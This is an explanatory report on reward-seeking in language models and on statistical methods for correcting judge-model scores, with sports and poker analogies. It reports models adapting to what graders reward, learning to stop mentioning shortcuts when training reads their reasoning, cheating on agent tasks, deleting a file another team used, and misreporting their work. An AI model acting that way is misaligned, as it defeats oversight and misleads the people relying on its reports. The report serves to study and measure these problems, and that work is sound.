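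| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The information about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by 68 at the late one.

At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer than before, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. That would explain a fall in both columns, but not why the difference between them is much larger at the late checkpoint.

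Further evidence comes from 14 sets of programming tasks and three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Neither option is better, so a model has no reason to switch for the sake of quality. On average, later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preference more often. When the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, the results changed little during training, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to whatever they read.

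The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and it comes from a single training run whose checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the programming settings they tested, where reinforcement learning is intensive and the signs of grading are obvious. In a separate experiment, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. This suggests that learning to exploit particular errors can also make a model more responsive to graders in general.

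### When reward-seeking spreads

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues (December 2026), gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many settings, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* had made a similar prediction with a simpler model.

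Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that a useful habit works in only one kind of task, while the strategy of finding out what the grader checks works in all of them but starts out 1,000 times weaker. Each reward strengthens whatever produced it. If the training covers m kinds of task, each habit gets only 1/m of the practice and the general strategy gets all of it. If strength grows exponentially with practice, and there are ten units of practice in total, then

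strength of the general strategy relative to a habit = 0.001 × e^(10 − 10/m)

| Kinds of task | Relative strength of the general strategy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 8.1 |

The habit always stays ahead when there is only one kind of task, but the general strategy overtakes it when the same total amount of training is divided among four kinds. The example leaves out a lot, including the possibility that an honest general skill, such as understanding what the user wants, spreads in the same way.

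In *Physics of RL*, greater variety can make up for a lower initial probability of the strategy. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in that probability requires variety to grow by a roughly constant factor.

The o3 results fit these predictions but don't test them, because the later checkpoints had received more training. A proper test would compare two runs that used the same amount of computation but different numbers of task types.

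Other experiments suggest that the starting model also matters. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four games with built-in flaws, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, but reinforcement learning produced less cheating than they expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalise cheating from one problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples of cheating, OpenAI's gpt-oss models generalised it much more readily.

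Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that would do well in training, so training could favour the others just as much. For example, a model might perform well because it wants to influence later versions of itself. Højmark and colleagues' measure wouldn't distinguish that model from one that valued a high score for its own sake.

### Training on the written reasoning

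Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training acts directly on this text. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

During the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features that tend to accompany cheating became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

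If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number mentioned in the model's text would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a slight improvement, although the total had risen by 26%.

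In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so training on the reasoning probably caused the model to stop mentioning it. It is less clear why cheating increased, because the features of the solutions are only an indirect sign of cheating and the comparison covers only two runs.

Something similar could happen in basketball. Draymond Green said openly that he had chased a triple-double. If the NBA fined players for admitting this, fewer would admit it, but just as many might still do it.

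### Cheating by released models

Researchers can also measure what models do rather than what they write. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

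Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. An agent can do that without trying to impress a grader, so the cheating rates measure bad conduct in general, not just reward-seeking.

Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario five times, so each model had at least 125 runs. Unless the true number is far higher, the difference between Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, could easily be chance. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance. Company policy can't fully explain the variation, because Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Unlike Gao and colleagues' experiment, the tracker compares finished products that differ in many ways,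 so it can't show how much of the cheating came from optimisation pressure.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured the gap between score and real success on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes came from cheating. Telling the models not to cheat, and warning them that cheating meant failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four of the models cheated more when given an anti-cheating instruction.

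Estimates like these depend on who or what detects the cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in records of its tests. It treats the results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by planting opportunities to cheat in its tasks and using a program to detect when a model takes them. The count is reliable for the planted opportunities, but a model may also find others.

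Cheating doesn't prove that a model was aiming for a grader's approval. *why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models often misreport their work without any sign in their reasoning that they planned to deceive. Models that cheated more also tended to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a program that doesn't exist. A general habit of producing something that looks like an answer could explain both the cheating and the invented answers. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent", but says it increasingly resembles that of a system motivated to perform well in training and tests.

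### Do athletes aim at the evaluator?

The NBA's heave rule is close to Højmark and colleagues' test. The rule changed only how a missed heave affected the player's own shooting percentage, and players then attempted heaves far more often. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what the evaluator counts, and the players' response fits that definition. Shooting percentage isn't a learned evaluator, but the response is better evidence that players aim at a score than anything available for model-based ratings.

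A player's reasons, such as wanting a better contract, are easier to understand. Nobody knows whether the o3 checkpoints had a comparable further purpose. Players also have teammates who notice selfishness, and they care about winning for reasons other than their statistics.

Players and trained models differ most in how their behaviour arises. An NBA player learned basketball over many years from coaches, opponents and results, and most of what he does on the court would stay the same if the league stopped publishing shooting percentages. Reinforcement learning strengthens a model's habits according to the grader's scores, and it does this many thousands of times. The closest equivalent in sport would be an academy that selected and coached children from the age of six solely to raise one rating, without checking whether they won.

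## Methods for correcting a learned evaluator with real results

If training raises the score while lowering real quality, a developer needs a better measure of quality to detect the decline. For AI systems, that measure is usually human grades, which are slow and expensive to collect, so developers tend to have many model scores and few human grades.

One option is to replace the human grades with the judge model's scores. The average of thousands of scores is very steady, but if the model tends to score answers too high, the average stays too high however many answers it grades. Similarly, a club that rates its attack by expected goals (xG) alone gets a steadier number but keeps the xG model's errors. Multi-calibration and the residualised rating of Bajons and Kook reduce some of these errors but leave others.

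The alternative is to base the estimate on real results and use the model's scores only to reduce noise. A bad model then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a judge model marks 10,000 answers right or wrong and passes 80% of them. People then grade a random sample of 400. In that sample the judge passes 79% and people pass 71%, so the judge is too generous by 8 percentage points. The corrected estimate is

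0.80 + (0.71 − 0.79) = 0.72

or in general

estimate = average judge score on all answers + average of (human grade − judge score) on audited answers

Because the sample is random, its average gap will match the average across all 10,000 answers, apart from chance. Adding the gap therefore cancels the judge's error, whatever caused it. The estimate can also be written as 0.71 + (0.80 − 0.79), which starts from the human grades and adds 0.01 because, by chance, the judge failed a slightly larger share of the sample than of the full set.

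The sample has to be random. The hockey writers compared recorded shot locations with video only for goals, so the errors they found may not apply to shots that missed.

The variance of the estimate is approximately

variance of judge scores / all answers + variance of (human grade − judge score) / audited answers

With 10,000 answers, the first term is tiny. The second is small if the judge's scores closely track the human grades. A constant error does no harm, because it has no variance. In the example, the human grades alone have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The table shows what the judge adds:

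| Answers on which the judge and people disagree | Standard error, basic estimate | Standard error, tuned estimate | Human grades needed to match the tuned estimate without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1,070 |
| 12% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 750 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 515 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 2.2 | 420 |

The uncorrected judge has a standard error of only 0.4 points, but its average is about 8 points too high.

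When disagreement reaches 30%, the basic estimate is less precise than the human grades alone. The tuned estimate avoids this with a method from *PPI++* (2023), which multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

estimate = average human grade + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on audited answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic estimate, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The method calculates λ from the data, and λ is smaller when the judge's scores are less closely related to the human grades. With 12% disagreement, the best value is about 0.78, which gives an estimate of 0.718.

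### Removing luck from poker

Poker researchers used a similar idea to solve a different problem. They had real results for every hand, but luck made them very noisy. In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. They won by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Professionals consider that margin huge, but its statistical significance was only borderline.

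Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, proposed using a value function to remove much of the luck. Each time the dealer turns over a card, the method adds a correction to the player's winnings:

correction = average predicted value over all possible cards − predicted value after the actual card

Suppose a strong card and a weak card are equally likely, and the value function predicts that the player will win 10 chips after the strong card and lose 2 after the weak one. The average is 4, so the correction is −6 after the strong card and +6 after the weak one. If the value function had the two predictions the wrong way round, the corrections would be +6 and −6. These would make the results noisier, but they would still average zero, so over many hands they wouldn't favour any player. In effect, AIVAT calculates an action value for the dealer and subtracts it from the player's result.

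When the researchers know a player's strategy, as they do for their own program, the method applies the same correction to that player's random choices. It also averages over the other private cards the program could have held. In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, this reduced the standard deviation by 68%, so a study needs less than a tenth as many hands. The value function came from a crude version of the game that didn't distinguish between most cards. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports an even larger reduction for DeepStack, a stronger poker program.

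Burch and colleagues point out that players can't improve their AIVAT estimate by adapting their play to the value function. Players can raise ratings based on action values by adapting their play, as in the example of the pointless passes between a centre-back and a midfielder. AIVAT is hard to apply to sport, though, because it needs the exact probability of each chance event. We can calculate the probability of drawing an ace, but the probability that a shot goes in off the post has to come from a model, which may be wrong.

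The guarantee also requires researchers to choose the value function before they see the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) show that choosing it afterward can produce false findings, using 10,000 hands that the program Pluribus had played against human professionals. By adjusting the value function to fit those hands, they could make each of the 14 players appear to have won, and also to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance both times. When they adjusted it to make the results vary as little as possible, every player appeared to win about 2 big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses.

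The original analysis of Pluribus didn't have this flaw. Pluribus lost 0.070 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.088, but by AIVAT's estimate it had played well enough to win 0.048, with a standard error of 0.025.

Kim and Sandholm also gave less weight to hands where their value function was uncertain. This cut the standard error from 0.099 to 0.075, equivalent to needing 43% fewer hands for the same precision. But their unweighted estimate was noisier than simply counting chips, so the weighted estimate needs only about 27% fewer hands than counting chips does. Weighting can introduce bias, which they estimated at only 0.003 big blinds.

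### Correcting judge models

In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, a general method for combining many predictions with a few real measurements. The audited-sample estimate is its simplest form. PPI doesn't need the known probabilities that AIVAT depends on, because the audit measures the model's error directly. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds a condition similar to the one for poker, that the model making the predictions was not trained on the audited cases. A developer who retrains a judge on 400 human grades therefore needs different grades to measure the new judge's error.

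Judge models can save less human work than their accuracy suggests. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for right-or-wrong grades, no unbiased method that audits at random can multiply the value of the human grades by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades. With a correlation of 0.7, the judge can at best double the value of each human grade, even if it scores millions of answers. They also proved that the gain can't exceed a factor of two when the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the system being tested is right. A developer testing a new system that is better than every available judge is in this position.

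High agreement doesn't guarantee a gain either. If a system is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its scores contain no information.

In tests with models from 2024, right-or-wrong judge scores produced a gain above two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability helped a little. Larger gains should be possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

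Dorner and colleagues also show how an uncorrected judge can rank good systems in reverse. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 84 right, and marks other systems by its own answers. System A gets the same 84 right and 6 more, while System B gets the same 84 right and 12 more. The judge marks those additional correct answers wrong, so it gives A 94 and B 88, although their true scores are 90 and 96.

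| | Correct answers | Answers the judge marks as correct |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 94 |
| System B | 96 | 88 |

The judge fails a system each time it avoids one of the judge's mistakes, so the better system gets the lower mark.

#### Borrowed corrections

An older correction comes from medical testing, where a test with known error rates can estimate how common a disease is. The *Rogan–Gladen* formula uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it fails:

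estimate = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI is more precise than this formula when samples are large. The formula is still attractive because a developer could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new system, without paying for more human grades. Reusing them works only if the judge makes the same kinds of error, equally often, on every system's answers.

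Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption on two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate in biology. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
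| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate audits | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled the judge's error, and nothing in its interval indicated a problem. The error grew because the formula's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error in the numerator.

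Separate audits with PPI++ found the right winner but overstated its lead, and the interval just missed the true value. This may be the result of an unlucky audit, since the method is right on average but not in every audit. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, PPI++ correctly found no clear difference, while the uncorrected judge and the shared correction both favoured Qwen. Fiedler recommends reporting how well the judge performs on each system's answers and weakening any conclusion when it performs badly. Many reports fall well short of this, giving raw judge scores with neither a correction nor a margin of error.

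PPI can also be used outside chatbots. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to evaluate search results, where people grade individual documents but the developer wants a score for the whole list.

### Why corrections expire

An audit measures the judge's average error on the answers a system gives at the time. If training changes the answers, the average error can change even though the judge hasn't. Suppose the judge and people both give plain answers an average score of 0.75. For answers padded with impressive but useless detail, the judge gives 0.95 and people give 0.55. At first, 20% of the answers are padded. Training against the judge raises the share to 60%.

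| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Judge's average with the original correction of −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Human average | 0.71 | 0.63 |

With the original correction, the system seems to have improved by 8 points, when it has got worse by 8. A new audit would find a gap of 0.24 and fix the estimate. A separate correction for each kind of answer would also have worked if the developer had known about padding, but training may expose weaknesses that nobody has listed.

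Audits therefore have to sample the answers that users receive from the current policy. A developer who generates 16 answers to each prompt and delivers the one with the highest score should audit the delivered answers, because selection favours those that the judge overrates. The 400 human grades then have to be collected again as the policy changes.

Soccer hardly has this problem. Every match adds new shots with known results, so an analyst can compare xG with goals in the current season.

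### Retraining and combining reward models

New human grades can also improve the evaluator itself. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three judge models in three ways on answers to hard mathematics problems. Each judge had to pick the right answer from a pair containing one right and one wrong answer. Judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger ones. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

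Retraining changed accuracy on the older answers only slightly, by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. Continuing to train an existing judge on new answers balanced accuracy on old and new answers better than training on either set alone.

These results support regular retraining, but the test was fairly mild. Singh and colleagues measured how older judges perform on newer models, but nobody had trained those models to score well with these particular judges, so the results don't show how well judges withstand optimisation pressure. Gao and colleagues estimated how much retraining helps under such pressure, but only by calculation.

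Another remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. Averaging the scores reduces errors that differ between the models, such as those that Banerjee and colleagues found. A stricter rule uses the lowest score, so an answer has to do well with every model. If one answer in 10,000 fools each of two models, and their flaws are unrelated, only one in 100 million fools both. The second model adds no protection against a flaw they share.

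Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that shared flaws are common, even among strong judges from different companies. That study used fixed answers, and training could make the problem worse by steering a system towards the errors that the whole ensemble shares. An ensemble can still help a developer choose which answers people should check, because those on which its members disagree are good candidates. But checking more of those answers makes the sample unrepresentative, so the developer has to correct for this when calculating the average.

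### Making a score harder to game

Better statistics don't remove the incentive to exploit a score. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) discusses ways to design measures that are harder to game, but it supports them with examples and doesn't test them.

Using several measures helps if gaming one lowers the score on another. A player who holds the ball to protect his shooting percentage would lose points in an action-value rating that penalises wasted chances. The benefit is smaller when the measures overlap, as do the five overall NBA ratings that Franks and colleagues examined. Manheim warns that complicated combinations of measures make gaming harder for the designer to spot.

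Keeping a measure secret prevents people from aiming at its details, but secrecy becomes less effective as they see who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore considers it most useful for measures that change after each use, like exam questions. Secrecy should lose its effect especially quickly in reinforcement learning, because the system being trained receives so many scores.

Random checks don't need a secret rule as long as the system can't predict which cases people will inspect. Suppose cheating earns a system one extra unit of reward and people check 4% of its answers. The penalty for getting caught has to exceed 25 units before cheating lowers the system's average reward, and it has to be even larger if the checkers miss some of the cheating. Such rare, large penalties would also make training less stable. Once the results of the checks affect training, the system may learn to fool the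 checkers too, so the developer needs a separate set of human grades used only for measurement.

Manheim also suggests rewarding people for reaching a standard rather than for getting the highest possible score. This removes the reason to push a measure to extremes, but makes the standard a target. After regulators limited airline crews' working hours, airlines scheduled crews as close to the limit as they could. NBA players' habit of finishing on round numbers suggests that a threshold can change behaviour even when no money depends on it.

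It also helps to ask, before adopting a measure, how people might game it. Someone who had asked this about shooting percentage might have thought of the heave rule decades earlier.

The most awkward proposal is to choose part of the measure after the results are in. A league could publish ten statistics and wait until the season ends to decide which ones count towards a bonus. Players couldn't concentrate on one number, but whoever makes the choice could favour particular players. In poker, Kim and Sandholm could make any player a winner or a loser by choosing the value function afterwards. To prevent this, Manheim proposes fixing a random procedure in advance. If the league announces that it will pick three of the ten statistics at random, neither the players nor the league can know beforehand which ones will count.
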